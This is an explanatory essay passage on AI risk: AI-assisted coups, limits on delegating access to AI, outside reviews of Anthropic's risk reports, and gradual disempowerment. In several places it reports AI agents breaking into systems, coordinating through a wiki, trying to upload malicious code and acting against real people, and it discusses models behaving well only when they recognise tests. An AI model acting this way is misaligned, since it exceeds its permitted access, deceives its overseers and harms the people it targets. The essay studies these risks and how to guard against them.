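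In all three cases a human gives the orders, so the objection that AI cannot act alone is true. But this does not make anyone safer, because the objection relies on the many people who might refuse those orders, and AI replaces them. The leader deserves most of the blame. Prevention has to come much earlier, when a legislature is deciding whether to buy the robots or a developer is deciding who may change a model's training, because fewer people are in a position to refuse after that.

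Some limits remain. Robots need fuel, spare parts and repairs, and a population can go on strike. Armies are also cautious about unproven equipment. These limits would probably protect a large country for some years. They would give less protection to a small country whose leader needs only a few hundred loyal guards.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly propose ways to restore the lost opportunities to refuse. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors would look for secret loyalties. Several independent bodies would have access to the most capable systems, and armed forces would buy AI from more than one developer.

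People who worry about AI takeover want AI that reliably does what humans tell it, so training an AI to refuse orders creates a difficulty for them. The two aims are easier to reconcile if the AI only refuses and does nothing further to resist. A robot that refuses to fire on a parliament blocks only that order, but if it went on to arrest the president for giving the order, it would be starting a takeover itself.

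### Can people withhold access?

Both kinds of takeover require somebody to give AI a great deal of power. The delegated access version of the objection says that people can decline to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but are still "normal" technologies in their sense. In their view, an organisation gives a system more power as it proves reliable, and can stop at any point.

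In September 2026, in their longest discussion of safety since that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan applied their view to the summer's break-ins. Besides the Hugging Face incident, they considered how OpenAI's agents also used an old wiki to communicate with one another and attacked a public software repository to try to upload malicious code. They did not conclude from these incidents that people can no longer control AI.

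*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also compares that view with *AI 2027*. The two sides disagree more about what people will do than about what they should do. Both want people to keep AI away from power it hasn't earned, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect a frightened committee to hand over that power anyway.

Competition is one reason to expect this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called on developers to "pace the frontier" because safety work is not keeping up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses company actions that a critic, Nathan Calvin, thinks conflict with that call. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion of computing power and spends heavily on speeding up AI research. It has also dropped a commitment from its safety policy to unilaterally slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable.

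Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business that began before his call, and that the company needed a more flexible policy. He listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting California's SB 53. He also argued that a responsible company influences the rest of the industry far more if it is at the frontier. He may be right, but a developer that holds this view has a strong reason not to withhold access for long, even when it would like everyone to slow down together.

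Deception is another reason access may be hard to withhold. A system that wants influence has an incentive to behave well until people give it some, so Carlsmith expects it to show testers the usefulness and good conduct they are looking for. This works only if the system knows when it is being tested, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats such awareness as a precondition of the power-seeking argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as a limitation, that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, a good record in small tasks would be weaker evidence for trusting a system with large ones.

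People can also lose the ability to withdraw access while keeping the right to, even if no AI plans it. Suppose a benefits office replaces 200 clerks with an AI system. In the first month, the manager could turn it off and call the clerks back. Three years later, the manager can still turn it off, but the clerks have other jobs and the office has redesigned its forms for the software, so nobody would get paid.

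Narayanan and Kapoor's approach addresses each point. They expect competition to hurt companies that deploy unreliable AI. The history of self-driving cars gives this some support, since Uber gave up its self-driving division less than three years after the Tempe crash, while the more cautious Waymo went on to carry paying passengers. They would guard against deception with narrow access, monitoring and circuit breakers, which can work even if the AI is only pretending to behave well. Narrow access would also reduce dependence, because an office that uses AI for one step of its work can replace it more easily than one that has handed over the whole process.

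The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That would not make the essay false, and one can at least partly check whether people withhold access.

Some organisations have taken access away from AI systems that misused it. The UK AI Security Institute was routinely giving agents internet access when agents in its July tests acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute has since ended this practice. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this response.

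People also need to know what access they have granted before they can withhold it, and this part of the record is worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to find out which of its models had reached the internet by mistake. The company's first search, of about 141,000 test records, missed the break-in from January. The company found it in August, after about seven months of not knowing that its model had attacked somebody. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

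Agents have a lot of access by late 2026. They manage a shop and a café and work inside real accounts. At Binance, thieves could misuse them through one company's internal tools. Access inside the developers matters more for a takeover, because the most capable models run there first. According to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Calvin also complains that a weaker safety framework, written to supplement the company's main policy, has no binding rules about using models internally. A new model at a developer may start by building the next one, without first proving itself on less important work.

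*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that researchers understand too little about how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to loss of control, so it focuses on outside factors such as where and for what purpose people deploy the model. A company can already check a model's permissions, but nobody can yet identify its goals with confidence. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to concentrate on access, even if their forecast turns out to be too optimistic.

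The forecast is most convincing for organisations such as power companies and hospitals, where mistakes have serious consequences, regulators keep watch and managers can refuse without falling behind rivals. The delegated access version lowers the risk for these organisations, but much less for AI developers and armed forces, which have rivals and strong reasons for secrecy. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their original analysis, so little of it applies to coups.

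### Bans and oversight can fail together

If individual organisations cannot be relied on to refuse, governments could refuse on everyone's behalf. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI. Scientists may be unable to build extremely powerful systems, or the world may ban them. If neither happens, the systems' goals may let people live, or people may reliably detect and disable systems whose goals do not.

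Cappelen and colleagues present these as layers of Swiss cheese, so one working layer is enough. The ban and detection depend most directly on people saying no. They think a ban is hard because every country would have to agree to it despite wanting the benefits for itself. Detection is hard because it has to be more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

As with Uber's safeguards in Tempe, the risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a ban and detection each have a 50 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail 25 percent of the time. But a race between countries would make governments less willing to agree to a ban and companies less willing to pause while they check a suspicious model. If the race alone determined whether both layers failed or both held, both would fail 50 percent of the time.

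Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident could win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt this, because people who profit from AI can describe a small accident as a glitch they know how to fix, and a very large one may come too late. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, attributing its models' break-ins to a misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. Sterri and Skjelbred think sudden job losses would be harder to explain away and could lead labour movements in many countries to demand a ban. However, their plan might involve letting automation hurt people to make them angry enough, which Sterri and Skjelbred admit is ethically dubious. It could also bring to power an authoritarian government that might want AI for other reasons.

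### What METR's reviews imply for human gatekeepers

Outside evaluators are another kind of gatekeeper. In autumn 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

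A simple calculation shows why the reason matters. For a model to cause a catastrophe in this way, it has to be capable of doing so, it has to try, and the people and software guarding it have to fail:

risk = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(guards fail, if it tries)

If there is a 1 percent chance that the model is capable enough, the risk is at most 1 percent, whatever the other two numbers are. If the next model has a 50 percent chance of being capable enough and the other two numbers are still unknown, the risk could be as high as 50 percent. The first model's harmless record would not show how good the guards are, because they never had to stop anything that could have caused a catastrophe.

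The delegated access version depends on the third number being small, and METR's finding is not evidence that it is. Anthropic argues in its report that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. But if a model did have it, the company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Limited capability offers protection while it lasts, but it can be hard to tell when it has ended. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

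METR's own position shows how much an outside gatekeeper depends on the company it checks. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help competitors. That is a legitimate concern for a business in a race, but the redactions prevent the public from checking the evidence for itself.

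There are signs that developers will let outsiders look. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, of the risks from agents working inside their own companies. A useful next step would be to test the guards directly by planting harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work and counting how many the guards catch. If they caught 300 out of 300, an analyst could be about 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1 percent of such actions. The test would still leave doubt about whether a capable AI trying to get past the guards would choose the kinds of actions the testers had thought of.

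## Gradual disempowerment: catastrophe without a planner

Gradual disempowerment has no planner, unlike the takeover scenarios, which all have either an AI that seeks power or a leader who uses AI to get it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to let AI do more of the work. Their argument does not need a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that turns on its owners.

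### Institutions that no longer need people

Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and consent. A company that treats its staff badly loses them to a rival. A government needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army. Songs, beliefs and slogans spread only if people repeat them. From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much of the pressure on institutions to serve people comes from this dependence.
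2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Organisations that use the substitute outcompete those that don't.
4. The pressure to serve people weakens, even if people keep their formal rights.
5. Each institution that stops responding to people makes the others harder to correct.
6. Eventually people cannot get their influence back.

Taxes show how this might work. Suppose a country raises $125 billion a year, $100 billion of it from workers. If the workers strike for a month, the government loses about $8 billion, almost 7 percent of its yearly revenue, so ministers have to listen. Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises $200 billion a year, of which workers pay $20 billion and five AI companies pay $36 billion each. A month's strike would cost the government less than 1 percent of its yearly revenue, but it would lose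 18 percent if one of the companies moved abroad.

One of the companies then asks for water that a farming town also needs. Ministers have a strong reason to side with the company, which can also pay for AI that writes a different persuasive message for every voter. Because automated firms pay most of the taxes, the government makes it easier to replace workers, and the workers' share of tax revenue falls further. The town can lose its influence without anyone wanting it to, and everyone involved may be acting lawfully and sensibly.

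*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to one that relies on oil revenue. It proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process) while governments still depend on workers enough to want the tax.

Oil states are probably the nearest thing to a test of this link, and the results are mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the strength of a country's institutions when the money arrives matters. But even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, and AI could replace them too, so the comparison may understate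 the danger.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

The third step, competition, is the main subject of Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or AI systems carry out its parts. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

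His main story is about a "production web." Companies buy software that does their managers' work, and those that refuse fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and other industries come to trade mostly with one another. Goods are cheap and laid-off workers get generous payments, so it is hard to argue for stopping. By the time people realise the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

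Critch tells the story several times with different details, but it always ends the same way because the pressure to produce is the same. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of losing their business to digital currencies.

Critch offers two descriptions of the cause. In the first, many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excluded people. He thinks both can be true, just as chemistry and biology can both describe a body, but the first suggests making every agent care about human survival, while the second suggests reducing the competition. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, adds that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, may explain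 such a failure better than the choices of particular firms.

How fast competition would exclude people depends on how much keeping them slows growth. Suppose one company reinvests 99 percent of its profits, and another reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on its neighbours. If growth depends only on reinvestment, the second company will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, which is a fairly small loss. But if having people approve every decision halved the first company's growth rate, it would grow only 100-fold in the same period. Competition may therefore threaten people's control over decisions much more than their comfort.

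### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society by asking who is accountable for the AI. They begin by asking whether one unified group, such as a company or an army, was primarily responsible for creating it. If not, the harm comes from "diffusion of responsibility," as in the production web. If there was such a group, the type depends on what its members expected and intended:

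- They did not expect the AI to have a large effect.
- They expected a large effect but not a harmful one.
- They foresaw the harm and let it happen for profit or influence, which Critch and Russell call "willful indifference."
- They were criminals who intended harm.
- They were acting for a state that intended harm.

Their real-world example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares within minutes, though prices soon recovered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Experts dispute how much difference he made, but the case shows that an investigation can find a wrongdoer in what first looked like an accident of the system.

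A company's place in the classification can also change as it learns more. An employer that replaces its staff with AI before anyone has noticed an effect on politics is one contributor among thousands. An AI company that lobbies against a remedy after its own research has shown the effect is closer to willful indifference. Critch and Russell compare the AI industry to the oil and tobacco industries, which people created and then found very hard to regulate.

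### Harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 and fake media have destroyed much of people's trust. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow. A healthier society might have recovered from the same attack.

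One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But Covid also showed that connected countries can share vaccines and recover, so the example also supports the objection.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) focuses on polycrises, groups of crises that make one another worse and together do more damage than they would separately. AI could cause one by weakening society's ability to cope. For example, inequality could lead to unrest, repeated cyberattacks could use up officials' time and money, and disinformation could make it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people with private hospitals and gated homes would have less reason to act. The result might be a few people with extreme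 power, a world in which "no human hand holds the wheel," or an AI takeover that a healthier society could have resisted.

Bales deliberately leaves most of AI's benefits out of the model, along with the possibility that an early accident would lead to better regulation. The model therefore shows that such a catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

| Account | Main cause | How it ends | Remedy it suggests |
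|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions need people less | People lose their influence, perhaps without any dramatic event | Protect people's influence while they still have it |
| Agent-agnostic process | Competition to produce | Automated industry excludes people | Reduce competition and make cooperation easier |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of them accountable for the whole | Any large harm to society | Give a regulator responsibility for the whole |
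| Accumulative risk | Small harms weaken society until something triggers a collapse | Sudden collapse | Monitor for warning signs across many kinds of harm |
| Polycrisis | Harms interact and exhaust society's ability to respond | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control or takeover | Preserve society's ability to respond |

All five could be true of one catastrophe, since each identifies different but-for causes. Critch has good reason to call competition a cause because laws can change how companies compete, even though people may take competition for granted as they do the oxygen in a fire.

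### When no single refusal would help

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands," the difficulty of saying who is morally responsible for what a government does when many officials contribute to it. Gradual disempowerment is an extreme case because the contributors include most managers, shoppers and voters.

Suppose the country in the tax example has 1,000 large employers, and workers would have kept their influence if 400 of them had kept their staff. All 1,000 replace their staff. One employer's refusal would have mattered only if 399 others had also refused, so each employer's degree of responsibility is 1/400. If a law would have stopped them all, the absence of that law has a degree of responsibility of 1.

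In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Nobody can feel the difference one press makes, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit thought each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

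Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that at least one press must make a noticeable difference, since the victims go from no pain to agony. Each torturer should therefore take into account a small chance of causing significant harm. If each of 1,000 employers is equally likely to be the one whose decision to replace its staff triggers a $1 trillion loss for the country, the expected harm from each decision is $1 billion. But an employer who is certain that the other 999 will replace their staff has no chance of triggering the loss. Parfit's principle still applies to that employer, because the principle concerns what the group does together.

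The torturers know what they are doing and have no good excuse. A manager who buys an AI system to save a struggling firm cannot see how the purchase affects the tax base, and she is probably right that refusing would achieve nothing. Her degree of blame is close to zero on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

She may still have a duty to help create an institution that can act. The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can have such a duty. If passers-by could free a trapped man only by working together, they can be responsible for failing to organise. Iris Marion Young, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), distinguished blame for past harm from a shared responsibility to change the arrangements that cause it, which is greater for people with more power to change them. On this view, the manager should support a rule that binds her competitors as well as her, but she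 need not apologise for automating. Legislators and the heads of AI companies have a much heavier duty, and people can blame them for neglecting it.

Critch and Russell give food safety as a precedent. People can't taste a trace of lead in a meal, but eating many such meals can damage their mental health. The US Food and Drug Administration protects people through testing and record-keeping that no individual could manage alone. AI's effect on people's influence would be harder to regulate, because laboratories can measure lead, but nobody has a comparable test for political influence. A country with strict rules might also lose companies to one with lax rules, as happens in one of Critch's stories.

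*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of preventing gradual disempowerment would have to happen in how societies use AI and provide for people who lose their jobs, rather than in the technology itself. Finance and labour ministries would then have at least as large a part in prevention as AI developers.

### The objection reversed

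The objection that AI systems cannot act alone is entirely true of gradual disempowerment, but in this scenario people's participation is itself the threat. People buy the systems, connect them, change the labour laws and re-elect the governments that change those laws. They help because each decision benefits them, and they have nothing to report, as a helper in a takeover plot would.

The delegated access version of the objection comes closest to an answer, since people could decide together to keep important roles for themselves. But granting power only to reliable systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do, would give it to the systems that replace people most successfully. Their approach could still slow the process, giving voters and legislators more time.

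AI's physical dependence on people offers protection only until robots can do the work of human technicians and builders. The argument for gradual disempowerment also holds if AI is a mere tool, because an AI with no will of its own could still replace a tax clerk, a soldier or a songwriter.

### People who fight back, vote or own shares

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit et al. and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes matters worse, leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the decline, and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. Jedlička thinks many of the workers AI displaces will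 be skilled professionals who can organise well. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that a uniform worldwide decline seems unlikely.

The Luddites are an awkward example because they lost. The British government sent soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Workers later won much more through unions and the vote, when factory owners and armies needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove that bargaining power, so resistance would have to succeed early. Jedlička doesn't expect a peaceful outcome either, and imagines open conflict between people who depend on AI for their living and those who have lost theirs.

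Voting is a more serious difficulty for the argument. In the tax example, the five companies pay 90 percent of the taxes but have no votes, so a party could win an election by promising to tax them more. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why elections would stop working. Companies might leave the country, AI might shape what voters believe, or governments might ignore election results because they no longer need people to obey. Each is possible, but none follows from the change in revenue alone.

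Countries have also coordinated against harms with many small contributors. In 1987 they agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Coordination was easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, finds the economic argument unconvincing because some people will still own capital and earn a great deal from it after wages disappear. These owners would have strong reason to replace an AI manager that stopped serving them. If so, a small group would hold enormous power, much as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe. That could be terrible for everyone else, but a legislature could at least identify the owners and tax them. The owners might still lose control while keeping their shares if they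 could not understand what their companies were doing or feared that any change would let a rival get ahead. Much would depend on whether their AI advisers told them the truth.

Another worry is that identifiable firms could avoid blame by pointing to "the system." Saying that competition forced a decision is close to saying that someone else would have made the same one anyway, which is a weak excuse. The contributors also differ greatly in size. One of the 1,000 employers could do little alone, but one of the five AI companies could do much more, especially if its lobbying defeated a tax that would otherwise have passed.

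### Evidence so far

The evidence is strongest for the second step, in which AI takes over people's roles, but even there it is mixed. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), a review of data on companies, investment and robots, finds that firms are adopting AI faster and that AI investment is large and concentrated. It does not find that AI is simply eliminating jobs, and interprets the change as tasks being redistributed while people still set goals and can overrule machines.

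The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by more than a tenth relative to other workers. That year, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the American labour market as a whole. Both findings could be right if AI affects beginners first.

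The largest study of individuals is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but problems became more common over time, and users rated conversations with more potential for harm more highly. The ratings support part of the argument, because a company that follows them could weaken its users' judgement without meaning to. The study also suggests that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone well before AI replaces anyone outright. If the teams' work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values. However, a person does not lose her influence over the government by letting a chatbot write her messages.

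*Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that the spiral has already begun in culture. It treats culture as the starting point because people get from it the values they use to govern the economy and the state, and it says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. That is stronger than the evidence supports. Bales, who takes the danger seriously, thinks disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

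None of this tests the fourth step, in which institutions respond less to people because they need people less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence as a number from 0 to 1, but only as shorthand, and nobody knows its current value. It also says that dependence on AI is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it.

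That condition suggests that the theory would be weakened if countries that come to rely on taxes from AI companies still responded to voters as well as before, or if organisations regularly took work back from AI when it served people badly, even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. The theory would be strengthened if policies that most voters opposed survived one election after another because governments could not afford to lose the AI companies. Ten uneventful years would prove little either way, because the theory predicts slow change, so its supporters should state in advance how much change they expect and by when.
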